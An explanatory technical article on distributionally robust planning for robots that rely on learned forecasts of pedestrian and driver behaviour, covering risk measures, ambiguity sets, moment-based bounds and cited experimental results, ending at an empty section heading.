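# Distributional robustness against errors in learned models of human behaviour in robot control

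## What goes wrong when a robot trusts a learned model of people?

Distributionally robust planning is a method of controlling a robot when the probabilities used to make its plan may be wrong. It suits robots that share space with people, such as delivery robots on pavements and automated cars in traffic. Such a robot needs to estimate where people will be a few seconds from now, usually with a statistical model fitted to recordings of human motion. An ordinary planner treats the model's output as correct. A distributionally robust planner treats it as one member of a set of plausible probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost over that set.

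### The forecast-and-plan loop

The ordinary planner repeats a loop several times a second. Sensors locate the people nearby, and the learned model turns their recent tracks into a forecast, which is a probability distribution over their future positions. The planner then works out a path, the robot follows the first small part of it, and the loop starts again with new measurements. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on a physical delivery robot with a laser scanner and two depth cameras. Their forecaster, a small neural network called Social-Implicit, needs less than 10 milliseconds per forecast, and the loop repeats every 100 milliseconds.

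The planning step is model predictive control (MPC). At each cycle the computer looks N steps ahead and solves this problem:

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + ℓ_N(x_N)

subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), with xₜ in free space at every step t.

Here xₜ is the robot's position and heading, uₜ its speed and turning rate, and f the equations of its motion. The cost ℓ grows with distance from the goal and with control effort, and ℓ_N penalises plans that end far from the goal. The forecast affects the plan only through the free space, which excludes a circle around each predicted pedestrian position. The robot executes u₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again a tenth of a second later.

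Replanning lets a robot recover from many prediction errors. If it wrongly predicts where someone will be in four seconds, it can correct the prediction about forty times before then. Replanning does not help if the robot detects the error only when the person is already within its braking distance.

Learned forecasts are still useful despite these problems. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that deep-learning methods dominate the large benchmarks, and Aslam and colleagues found a practical gain on their robot. They made ten runs with the learned forecaster and ten assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity, with one to three pedestrians walking set routes. With one pedestrian, the robot's closest approach was 0.50 m under the learned forecast and 0.31 m under constant velocity; with three, it was 0.26 m and 0.19 m. A forecast must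 meet harder demands when the planner relies on its probabilities as well as its predicted positions.

### Limits on risk

To use the whole distribution, let Z be the loss: the distance by which a pedestrian ends up inside the robot's safety zone. Z is negative when there is room to spare, and Z > 0 counts as a collision. A common safety rule is the chance constraint,

P(Z > 0) ≤ δ,

where δ is the collision probability that the designer will accept.

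Value-at-risk (VaR) expresses the same rule as a loss. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define it as the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ:

VaR_δ(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ δ }.

Requiring VaR_δ(Z) ≤ 0 is exactly the chance constraint. Both ignore how bad the collisions are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes severity into account, because it is the average loss in the worst δ share of outcomes:

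CVaR_δ(Z) = (1/δ) ∫₀^δ VaR_τ(Z) dτ.

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same δ, so CVaR_δ(Z) ≤ 0 is the stricter requirement.

Take a robot about to pass a pedestrian, with δ = 0.05 and these invented numbers:

| The pedestrian | Loss Z | Probability in the forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| walks straight on | −1.0 m | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| drifts towards the robot | −0.2 m | 0.08 | 0.08 |
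| turns across its path | +0.4 m | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Under the forecast, the collision probability is 0.02, so the plan satisfies the chance constraint. VaR is −0.2 m, since only 2% of outcomes are worse. CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes, 2% at +0.4 m and 3% at −0.2 m, which gives (0.02 × 0.4 − 0.03 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 0.04 m. A planner that requires CVaR ≤ 0 therefore rejects the plan and has to leave the pedestrian more room.

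Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example, in which two plans have almost the same costs in 80% of outcomes, but in the remaining 20% the first costs 3 and the second costs 10¹⁰. At δ = 0.3, VaR ignores the worst 30% of outcomes, including those in which the second plan costs 10¹⁰. The second plan therefore has the lower VaR, 1.99 against 2 for the first, although the first has the lower CVaR.

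### Randomness and error

All three quantities depend on the probabilities in the forecast column. Those probabilities already express randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty. Even if the 2% forecast is exactly right, and two of every hundred pedestrians in that position turn, nobody knows whether this particular one will. A chance constraint handles this randomness well, but it doesn't account for error in the forecast. In the table, six pedestrians in a hundred turn, so the plan breaks the 5% limit, and the true VaR and CVaR are both +0.4 m. The planner doesn't detect the problem because it computes with the forecast column. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the term epistemic uncertainty when such a gap comes from limited knowledge, often because the training data are scarce or too uniform.

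A planner can estimate a collision probability by sampling possible futures from the forecast and counting the collisions. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in this estimate but does not correct errors in the forecast. In the example, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 1.4 percentage points to 0.14, but the estimate converges to 2% when the true probability is 6%. Only observations of real people, in the training data or from the robot's sensors as it drives, can reveal this four-point error.

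### Where the error comes from

Even observations of real people do not help if the model cannot represent the behaviour they record. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term model inadequacy for cases where the best parameters training could find still give wrong predictions because of assumptions built into the model's structure.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, found a clear human example. Many robots use a "noisily rational" model of people, which gives an action a the probability

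P(a) = exp(θ R(a)) / Σ exp(θ R(a′)),

where R(a) is the expected reward of the action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and θ ≥ 0 sets how reliably people choose well. The formula always gives the best action the highest probability. Lowering θ to zero brings the model to even odds, and it can go no further. It can never rank an inferior action as the likeliest one.

People sometimes prefer the action with the lower expected reward. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a late fee. When the light turned red only 5% of the time, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people still chose to stop. A model from behavioural economics, which distorts probabilities and rewards, fitted these answers far better than the noisily rational model.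 When the light turned red 95% of the time, most people again stopped, which was now the better choice, and the two models fitted equally well.

In a second task, ten people in a laboratory stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up but collapsed 80% of the time. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, compared with 84% in an earlier study that the Stanford AI Lab describes. The arm with the noisily rational model often reached for the cup the participant wanted.

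These failures are mild. The driving choices were survey answers, and the two towers' expected rewards differ by only one point (21 against 20). When the rewards were far apart, people chose the better option in 93% of trials. A car that wrongly expects a cautious driver to accelerate waits too long. But Kwon and colleagues also simulated aggressive drivers, who accelerate when they should stop, and the noisily rational model mispredicted them too. That error could lead an automated car to turn left across their path.

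The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has the same weakness. Most neural forecasters that estimate uncertainty output a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) tests how well these distributions fit real drivers' behaviour. Cheng, Murray and Burdick took 10-second car tracks from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and made the task as easy as they could. Every test track had close matches in the training data, within two feet over the first two seconds and in similar traffic. They gave the model each car's true target lane. The forecast had to hold for only two seconds, as though the robot would then replan. For each δ, they computed the region that should contain all but a fraction δ of the tracks and counted how many left it.

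The best-fitting Gaussian was roughly valid for δ of 0.01 and above. Below that it was highly inaccurate, and mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better. The tested models often mispredicted the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude.

A synthetic test showed that a bigger dataset would not have fixed this. Cheng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points from a source that was Gaussian except for some uneven added noise, then checked it on ten million new points from the same source. At low δ, points fell outside the region about ten times as often as the model predicted, and more training data made no difference. When the noise was evenly spread, the region was much too large. Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution can therefore make a robot's behaviour either unsafe or more cautious than necessary.

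Low values of δ matter because the limit applies separately to each stretch of driving. A violation probability of 0.001 per ten seconds means about one violation every three hours. Cheng and colleagues put the probability for human drivers below 10⁻⁷ on the same scale, and argue that machines in safety-critical use need 10⁻⁸ or less.

Quantile regression learns the boundary of the region directly. It assumes no particular shape, so it avoids the Gaussian's problem, but it runs short of data. On highD the amount of data it needed grew in proportion to 1/δ, and extrapolating to δ = 10⁻⁸ gave trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. The estimate of the data needed is an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude, and 10⁻⁸ is a severe standard for the forecast alone, because a car that leaves its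 predicted region has not necessarily hit anything. Cheng and colleagues consider the usual remedy, which is to divide the safety requirement among several modules of the system, but they do not think it fair to assume that the modules fail independently, as this remedy requires, when one of them predicts human behaviour.

Scarce training data harms predictions well before such extremes. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) trained and tested four types of pedestrian forecaster separately on each of four filmed scenes. The average position error was between 0.2 and 0.6 m on the HOTEL scene, but between 1.1 and 4.1 m on ETH, which has little data. They attribute the larger errors to overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in a small training set.

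Even a large dataset may not match the conditions a robot meets in deployment. Forecasters generally assume that training and deployment data share a distribution, but according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, this rarely holds in practice. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch using about 45,000 traffic scenes from Waymo's driving data. They trained four transformer networks and one simple baseline, and kept back 15% of the scenes for testing. In one version they chose the test scenes at random. In the others they held back a particular kind of scene, so that none of that kind appeared in training. The table gives the average change from familiar to held-out scenes.

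| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Predicted collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background traffic, deleted for the test | +21% | −22% |
| Most safety-relevant | +11% | +26% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +13% | −5% |

A "collision" here means that a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path, so the last column measures forecast errors, not robot crashes. The safety-relevant row is still the troubling one, because the forecasts became less plausible where several vehicles' paths crossed. Harder scenes could explain part of any such decline, but the road-layout test is evidence that they don't explain all of it. The unfamiliar roads in that test were mostly long, straight corridors, and the simple baseline did about 5% better on them, while all four transformers did 8% to 37% worse.

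In a new place, a forecaster's confidence estimates can get worse by more than its accuracy does. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained a recent forecaster, DSTIGCN, on three scenes and tested it on the fourth, its average position error rose only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.62 m, but its calibration error rose from 0.109 to 0.196. Calibration error is the average gap between the share of pedestrians that a confidence region should contain and the share it does contain.

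Aslam and colleagues saw something similar when they took a forecaster trained on the ETH recordings and ran it on their robot. The average position error fell slightly. Their measure of the forecast's spread also fell, from 0.127 to 0.018, while the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the error relative to the forecast's spread, rose from 3.0 to 5.1. These numbers fit a narrower forecast with pedestrians further outside it better than they fit Aslam and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the forecast became broader and more cautious. Their planner didn't use the spread, but one with a chance constraint could have reduced its clearance because the forecast was narrower. People also behave differently around a robot than around one another, as Lo, Alkoby and Stone point out in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, and no recording of pedestrians alone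 can capture that shift.

Whatever its origin, a forecast's error grows the further ahead it predicts. If a forecast gets the heading of a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s wrong by 10 degrees, the predicted position is off by 10 cm after 0.4 seconds and by 1.2 m after 4.8 seconds. Forecasters that predict each position from the previous prediction can make this worse, because an early error shifts every later position. On the ZARA scene, DSTIGCN's error averaged 0.32 m over 4.8 seconds and was 0.67 m at the end. The final error was 2.1 times the average, a little more than steady growth over the twelve steps would produce.

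### From forecast error to collisions

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested how this error affects the planner. They simulated a robot in 268 scenarios taken from the pedestrian recordings and steered it with an MPC planner that uses the forecast's spread in both its cost function and a limit on collision probability. They tested each forecaster in its original version and in one retrained so that its confidence regions contain the right share of pedestrians. When a forecast is overconfident, those regions are too small and the robot passes too close to people.

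Retraining a forecaster called Social-STGCNN cut its calibration error on the UNIV scene from 0.132 to 0.056, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 29% to 15%. On the ETH scene, choosing a forecaster by its position error, as is common, would have favoured the more dangerous version of DSTIGCN. The original version had the smallest position error of all, 1.14 m, but the robot collided in 20% of runs. With the retrained version, the average position error was 3.25 m and the robot collided in 9% of runs.

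Across the sixteen pairs of forecaster and scene, collisions fell in ten, rose in five and stayed level in one. In four of the five where collisions rose, retraining had barely improved calibration or had made it worse, which fits the idea that calibration explains the change in collisions. But the samples are small. ETH has only 44 runs, so collision rates of 20% and 9% represent nine collisions and four. The pedestrians were also replayed from recordings, so they could not step aside.

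## How does planning against a set of distributions protect the robot?

The robot in Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' tests ran into some of the replayed pedestrians even with retrained forecasters. Distributionally robust planning assumes that some forecast error will remain. It keeps the learned forecast but changes how the robot calculates a plan from it.

### The plan with the best worst case

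Let u be a plan, ξ what the person does, J(u, ξ) the resulting cost and P̂ the forecast. An ordinary planner solves

min over u of E_P̂[J(u, ξ)].

A distributionally robust planner replaces P̂ with an ambiguity set 𝒜 and solves

min over u of max over P in 𝒜 of E_P[J(u, ξ)].

For each candidate plan, the inner maximum finds the distribution in the set under which that plan has the highest expected cost. The planner then chooses the plan whose worst-case expected cost is lowest. The worst distribution usually differs from plan to plan. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the inner step "nature's subproblem", as though an opponent picked the probabilities after seeing the plan. The opponent is a device for computing an upper bound on a plan's expected cost across the set, not a model of how pedestrians behave.

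Suppose an automated car can either cross a junction or wait as another driver approaches. The forecast gives a probability of 0.95 that the driver will yield. Crossing carries a penalty of 100 if the driver does not yield and none otherwise, while waiting always carries a penalty of 8. If p is the probability that the driver does not yield, the expected penalty for crossing is 100p. Under the forecast this is 5, which is less than 8, so the ordinary planner crosses.

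Now let the set contain every distribution in which p is within ρ of the forecast. The worst expected cost of crossing becomes 100 × (0.05 + ρ). With ρ = 0.05 it is 10, and the car waits. The decision switches at ρ = 0.03, where both actions cost 8. Whether waiting was wise depends on the true probability:

| True probability of not yielding | Expected cost of crossing | Cost of waiting | Result of waiting |
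|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 8 | wastes 3 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 8 | wastes 2 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 8 | no difference |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | saves 12 |

The decision here depends only on whether ρ is above or below 0.03. Any value below 0.03 leaves the ordinary decision unchanged, and all values above it lead to the same alternative decision.

Averaging over the possibilities is better than planning against a set when the designer knows how often each kind of error occurs. For example, if p were 0.20 in one encounter out of five and 0.06 in the others, the average would be 0.088, crossing would have an expected cost of 8.8, and an ordinary planner would wait without needing a set. A set is useful when the designer can bound the error but has no good basis for weighting the possibilities within that bound.

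### Putting the worst case in the collision limit

The same substitution works for a chance constraint. The planner accepts a plan only if

max over P in 𝒜 of P(Z > 0) ≤ δ,

where Z is again the distance by which a person ends up inside the robot's safety zone. Summers, in *Distributionally Robust Sampling-Based Motion Planning Under Uncertainty*, used a constraint of this kind to find paths through clutter. The simulated robot was a point moving among fixed rectangles, and all the uncertainty was in its own starting position and motion, so this was not a test with people or even with moving obstacles.

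In the previous section's pedestrian example, the forecast gave a 2% probability that the pedestrian would turn across the robot's path, the true probability was 6%, and the limit was 5%. If the set allows the probability of a turn to be up to ρ higher than forecast, the planner rejects the plan when ρ exceeds 0.03. A planner with ρ = 0.035 would therefore reject the dangerous plan even though its set excludes the true distribution, which is 0.04 away from the forecast.

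The constraint rules out any plan that exceeds the limit, even if the alternative is a long detour, whereas the cost version weighs safety against delay. If every plan exceeds the limit, the robot needs a fallback, such as braking. Some planners use both versions. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a car and a human driver approaching a crossing, where the driver may brake or drive on. The planner builds a tree of the driver's possible decisions over the next few seconds. At each branching point it takes the worst probabilities in the set, once for the cost and once for the collision limit. The two sets of probabilities can differ, so the planner may prepare for a combination that no single distribution could produce.

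### The guarantee and its condition

Call the true distribution P*. If P* is in 𝒜, then for any plan u

E_P*[J(u, ξ)] ≤ max over P in 𝒜 of E_P[J(u, ξ)].

The guarantee follows because a maximum is at least as large as every value it ranges over. The same argument covers collision probability and CVaR, and it doesn't require P* to be Gaussian or have any other particular shape. However, the chosen plan may not be the best one under P*. For example, the guarantee holds for the car that waits when p = 0.06, but waiting still wastes 2.

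If P* lies outside the set, the computed worst-case cost is not guaranteed to bound the true expected cost. With ρ = 0.05 and a true p of 0.20, the computed worst-case cost of crossing is 10, but the true expected cost is 20. The car in the example avoids harm only because it was already going to wait. If waiting had cost 12, the car would have crossed.

The planner that Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) present in *DR2-MPPI* limits the worst-case CVaR of the shortfall in clearance around each moving obstacle. They state that this bound holds only if the radius of the set of distributions is large enough to include the true one. They chose the radii for their experiments by trial, and do not claim that the resulting sets contain the true distribution with any stated probability. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any safety their robots showed in the experiments.

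At best, a designer can usually show that the set contains P* with a high probability, 1 − β. The overall probability of a collision is then at most δ + β, because the planner keeps the probability within δ if the set contains P* but guarantees nothing if it does not. This is a serious problem when the limit is very strict. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the standard that Cheng and colleagues proposed for machines, and β = 0.01, the guaranteed limit is about 1%.

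A larger radius does not help with behaviour that the model leaves out. Börve and colleagues assume they know how the driver brakes and how the driver drives on, and they learn only the probability of each. None of their distributions includes a driver who brakes, hesitates and then accelerates, whatever the value of ρ.

When the condition holds, planning for the worst case also corrects a bias caused by optimisation. Suppose a crowd has five gaps, each with a true collision probability of 4%, and the forecasts are off by up to three percentage points in either direction, with every error equally likely. If a planner picks the gap with the lowest forecast, that forecast will be 2% on average, because the planner tends to pick the gap whose risk is most underestimated. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, among other names, and Kuhn and colleagues note that several fields discovered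 it independently. Planning for the worst case adds three points to each forecast, so the figure for the chosen gap averages 5% and never falls below the true 4%.

The addition doesn't change which gap looks safest in this case, though it may make the planner reject all five. The ranking changes when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Beklaryan and colleagues allow a separate radius for each obstacle and each future time step, so a planner can prefer a gap beside someone standing still to one that depends on where a running child will be in three seconds.

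### From zero radius to every distribution

With ρ = 0 the set contains only the forecast, and the min-max problem becomes the ordinary one. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. The worst of these puts all its probability on the single worst outcome, so the problem reduces to

min over u of max over ξ of J(u, ξ).

If the set contains every possible distribution, the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, and the forecast no longer matters. Crossing the junction then has a cost of 100, and the car waits whenever a driver could conceivably fail to yield. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

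Börve and colleagues tested the range between these extremes in a simulation. The automated car and a human-driven car both start 15 m from the crossing at 20 km/h, and the probability that the driver brakes depends on how soon each car would arrive. The planner is allowed to violate a safety distance with a probability of up to 0.1. Each planner makes a single six-second plan and does not revise it. The robust planner keeps clear of the other car whether or not the driver brakes, regardless of the probability of either decision. Another planner is given the true probabilities. The distributionally robust planner learns from a sample of past decisions, and its radius shrinks as the sample grows.

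| Planner | Expected cost | Car crosses first | Safety distance violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no probabilities | 188.55 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 1,000 decisions | 45.32 | 50.0% | about 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 1 million decisions | 30.50 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust, 1 billion decisions | 24.36 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| True probabilities | 18.85 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

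A thousand decisions were enough to cut the expected cost by three quarters with almost no violations, but even with a billion, it was still 29% higher than with the true probabilities. Börve and colleagues suspect that their formula for the radius is too cautious.

The comparison leaves out the most natural alternative, a planner that uses the learned probabilities without a set. The learner is given the form of the simulated driver's formula and has to estimate only two numbers. A thousand observations would probably be enough to estimate them fairly well, so this planner might have come close to the bottom row with much less computation. The experiment is good evidence that using a set is less wasteful than ignoring probabilities, but it doesn't show that a set improves on using the learned probabilities alone.

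*RAT iLQR* (Nishimura, Mehr and colleagues, 2020) did make that comparison, using a simulated robot that has to pass a pedestrian crossing its path. The robot's forecast is a single Gaussian, but the pedestrian's actual motion comes from a mixture of several. In 30 runs with ρ = 0, the closest approach averaged 0.94 m and there was one collision. With a positive ρ, it averaged 1.26 m and there were no collisions. A difference of one collision in 30 runs could easily be chance, so the extra distance is more informative. Nishimura and colleagues calculated ρ from the pedestrian's true distribution, which a real robot wouldn't know.

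A third planner in the same test, PETS, collided four times even though it drew its samples from the true distribution. It had to search over whole sequences of steering and speed commands with a limited number of samples, and it did not account for later corrections when planning, so it could fail to find a good plan even with the correct probabilities.

### Risk aversion and doubt

CVaR, the average loss in the worst δ share of outcomes, can also be written as a worst case over distributions. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use this form:

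CVaR_δ(Z) = max of E_Q[Z] over all distributions Q with Q(ξ) ≤ P̂(ξ)/δ for every outcome ξ.

The imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/δ, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. In the pedestrian example, with δ = 0.05, the largest factor is 20. The opponent raises the probability of a turn from 0.02 to 0.40 and puts the remaining 0.60 on the next worst outcome, the drift towards the robot. The limit allows this because 20 times the drift's original probability is more than 1. The expected loss is 0.40 × 0.4 − 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.04 m, the same as the average loss over the worst 5%.

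CVaR is one member of a large family. Majumdar and Pavone describe the coherent risk metrics, which satisfy four conditions:

- A plan that costs at least as much in every outcome counts as at least as risky.
- A fixed extra cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Multiplying all costs by a factor multiplies the risk by the same factor.
- The risk of two costs together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

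Every metric that meets these conditions is a worst-case expected cost over some set of distributions. VaR fails the last condition, so it cannot be written this way.

Chow and colleagues extend the result to a sequence of steps. They let the opponent multiply the probability of each step by a factor, provided that the product of the factors along any complete path is at most 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the opponent could make one unlucky step 20 times as likely, or two steps about 4.5 times as likely each. They prove that the worst expected total cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the total cost. A planner that minimises CVaR therefore protects against model errors within this limit, even if its designer did not have model error in mind.

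Risk aversion and doubt are different, despite the mathematical link. At the junction with δ = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes contains all the cases in which the driver fails to yield, so the CVaR of crossing is 5/0.5 = 10. This is the same figure that ρ = 0.05 produced, so a car that uses δ and a car that uses ρ both wait. If years of observations then confirm that p is 0.05, the designer of the car that uses ρ can reduce ρ to zero, and that car crosses. The car that uses δ still waits, because δ expresses how much its designer dislikes bad outcomes, and better data give no reason to change that.

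Ambiguity sets also differ in the errors they cover. CVaR multiplies the forecast probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. If the forecaster has ruled out a turn, no choice of δ will make the robot allow for one. Some other ambiguity sets have the same limitation, including those based on relative entropy. Sets based on Wasserstein distance can move probability to outcomes that the forecast ruled out.

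A planner can apply both kinds of caution at once, as Beklaryan and colleagues do when they take the worst CVaR over a set of distributions. At the junction, ρ = 0.05 raises the worst-case probability of not yielding to 0.10, and δ = 0.5 then doubles its weight, so the planner assigns crossing a cost of 20. A designer who chooses cautious values for both may therefore get much more caution than either would produce alone.

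### Origins of the method

The idea comes from inventory planning. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (RAND, 1958), the economist Herbert Scarf studied how much of an item to buy before demand is known. He assumed that the buyer knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order quantity with the best worst-case result across all distributions with that mean and variance.

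Critics have called the distributionally robust newsvendor model too conservative, because its worst distribution puts all the demand on a few isolated values, which real demand seldom does. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, answer that the practical question is whether the recommended order is sensible. Similarly, an implausible worst-case pedestrian does no harm if the robot's path is reasonable, but stopping for no apparent reason is a warning sign.

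According to Kuhn and colleagues, El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry took the next step in 2003 by allowing the mean and variance themselves to be uncertain. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed their own set of this kind and showed how to size it from a finite sample so that it contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. The guarantee depends on the set containing the true distribution, and their result gave that condition a statistical basis. A few years later, other researchers began to build sets with an adjustable radius around a reference distribution. Robots with learned forecasts mostly use this version because the forecast is a natural centre for the set.

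Control engineers developed similar methods from work, begun in the 1960s, on controllers that keep working when the equations of a machine are slightly wrong. Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis later extended this work to errors in probability distributions, and Nishimura and colleagues based their pedestrian planner on that result. Summers instead brought the framework to robot motion planning from optimisation, and knew of no earlier use of it in that field.

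Economists have a related theory of how people choose. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people choose between betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and betting on one with an unknown mixture. Many prefer the known urn, although nothing suggests that its odds are better. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later described such people as choosing the option with the best worst-case expectation over a set of distributions, which is the rule the robot follows. Kuhn and colleagues cite this research in support of the method. The research shows that the rule resembles human caution, but not that a robot ought to follow it. In the junction example, the case for waiting depends on how often forecasts are wrong by more than three percentage points.

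## What if only the forecast's mean and spread are trusted?

A planner can build its ambiguity set from only the forecast's mean and covariance. The mean μ is the person's average predicted position at a given moment, and the covariance Σ is a matrix describing how widely the predicted positions spread around the mean in each direction. A moment-based ambiguity set contains every distribution with this mean and covariance, whether it is a bell curve, two separate clusters or a few isolated points. The planner therefore doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape, which Cheng and colleagues found very inaccurate for rare events.

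The mean and covariance alone limit how often a person can end up far from the predicted position. Along one axis, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of landing k or more standard deviations from the mean to at most 1/k². For k = 3 the limit is 11.1%, while a Gaussian gives 0.27%. Kuhn and colleagues describe the distribution that reaches the limit, which has probability 1/(2k²) at k standard deviations on each side and the rest at the mean.

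These sets have no radius ρ to shrink as data accumulate, so they always keep some distributions that the data would rule out.

### Summers's planner

In 2018 Summers used moment-based sets to keep a robot clear of obstacles with straight edges. Only movement towards the edge matters here, so the rule is simple. The worst-case probability of crossing the edge is at most δ if the robot's mean position is at least

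σ √((1 − δ)/δ)

away from it, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap between robot and edge. At δ = 0.1, the value in Summers's experiment, this is 3σ. A Gaussian would need 1.28σ.

The planner grows a tree of possible paths from the starting point. It picks a random point in free space, steers towards it from the nearest branches, and calculates how the mean and covariance change along each path. It keeps the stretches that have enough clearance and repeats until a branch reaches the goal. Computing times match those of the Gaussian version, because only the multiplier of σ differs. In the simulation with fixed rectangular obstacles, the paths kept further from the obstacles than those of a planner that ignored uncertainty, but the tree never reached one corner behind narrow gaps. *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints* (Renganathan,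 Shames and Summers, 2020) extended the planner to account for errors in the robot's perception of its surroundings.

### A controller for crowds

*Integrating Predictive Motion Uncertainties with Distributionally Robust Risk-Aware Control* (Ryu and Mehr, 2024) applies the idea to a learned forecast of pedestrians. The forecast comes from the neural network in *Trajectron++* (2020) and is often a distribution with several peaks. The controller draws 30 possible trajectories for each person from this forecast and uses them to calculate the mean and covariance of the person's position at each future moment. It plans 4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it interpolates between Trajectron++'s predictions, which are 0.4 seconds apart.

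For each person and step, the controller then places an ellipse around the mean position, just touching the robot's safety zone. The person is inside the ellipse when

(x − μ)ᵀ E (x − μ) + e ≤ 0,

where x is the person's position, the matrix E sets the shape of the ellipse, and the negative number e sets its size. The left-hand side is the loss. If the person stays inside the ellipse, there is no collision. The controller requires the CVaR of this loss to be at most zero under every distribution in the set, which comes down to

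e + tr(ΣE)/δ ≤ 0,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The derivation of the formula starts with the average of (x − μ)ᵀE(x − μ), which is tr(ΣE) for every distribution in the set because the average of a quadratic expression depends only on the mean and covariance. The expression is never negative, so the worst δ share of outcomes contributes at most tr(ΣE) to this average, and the average within that share is at most tr(ΣE)/δ. A distribution in the set reaches this bound if it puts a probability of 1 − δ exactly at the mean.

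Ryu and Mehr take the formula from *Distributionally robust control of constrained stochastic systems*. Under a single known distribution, a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint. But Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* that when only the mean and spread are trusted, the worst-case versions of the two limits are equivalent for a single constraint with a quadratic loss.

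The ellipse adds caution because the formula counts leaving the ellipse as a violation, even when a pedestrian does so by turning round and walking away from the robot.

### The price of allowing any shape

Suppose a person's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m along each axis, and the region is a circle of radius r. Then E is the identity matrix, e = −r² and tr(ΣE) = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the condition becomes r² ≥ 0.08/δ. For a Gaussian with the same spread, the circle needs a radius of only 0.2 √(2 ln(1/δ)). The table also gives the clearance from a straight edge under Summers's rule.

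| δ | Circle, any distribution | Circle, Gaussian | Straight edge, any distribution | Straight edge, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.26 m | 0.49 m | 0.87 m | 0.33 m |
| 0.10 | 0.89 m | 0.43 m | 0.60 m | 0.26 m |
| 0.15 | 0.73 m | 0.39 m | 0.48 m | 0.21 m |

Lowering δ from 0.15 to 0.05 increases the robust circle's radius by 0.53 m and the Gaussian circle's by 0.10 m. The robust rule becomes unusable at stricter limits, because the radius grows to 8.9 m at δ = 0.001 and to 2.8 km at Cheng and colleagues' limit of 10⁻⁸. The Gaussian radius at 10⁻⁸ is 1.2 m, which is far too small if real behaviour has heavier tails.

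The shape of the region also affects how far it must extend towards the robot. Ryu and Mehr use an ellipse with its short axis pointing at the robot, so sideways movement uses up less of the allowance. In the example, an ellipse twice as long as it is wide needs a half-width of 1.00 m at δ = 0.05, compared with 1.26 m for the circle.

The 1.26 m is necessary because of a strange distribution, in which the person stands exactly at the mean with 95% probability and is otherwise exactly 1.26 m away. *Generalized Gauss Inequalities via Semidefinite Programming* attributes the excessive caution of bounds like this one to such discrete worst cases. A designer could exclude them by assuming that the probability density never rises with distance from the mean, which would cut the radius to 0.89 m. But the assumption fails for a pedestrian who could pass an obstacle on either side, because that forecast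 has two peaks.

### Searching for a plan

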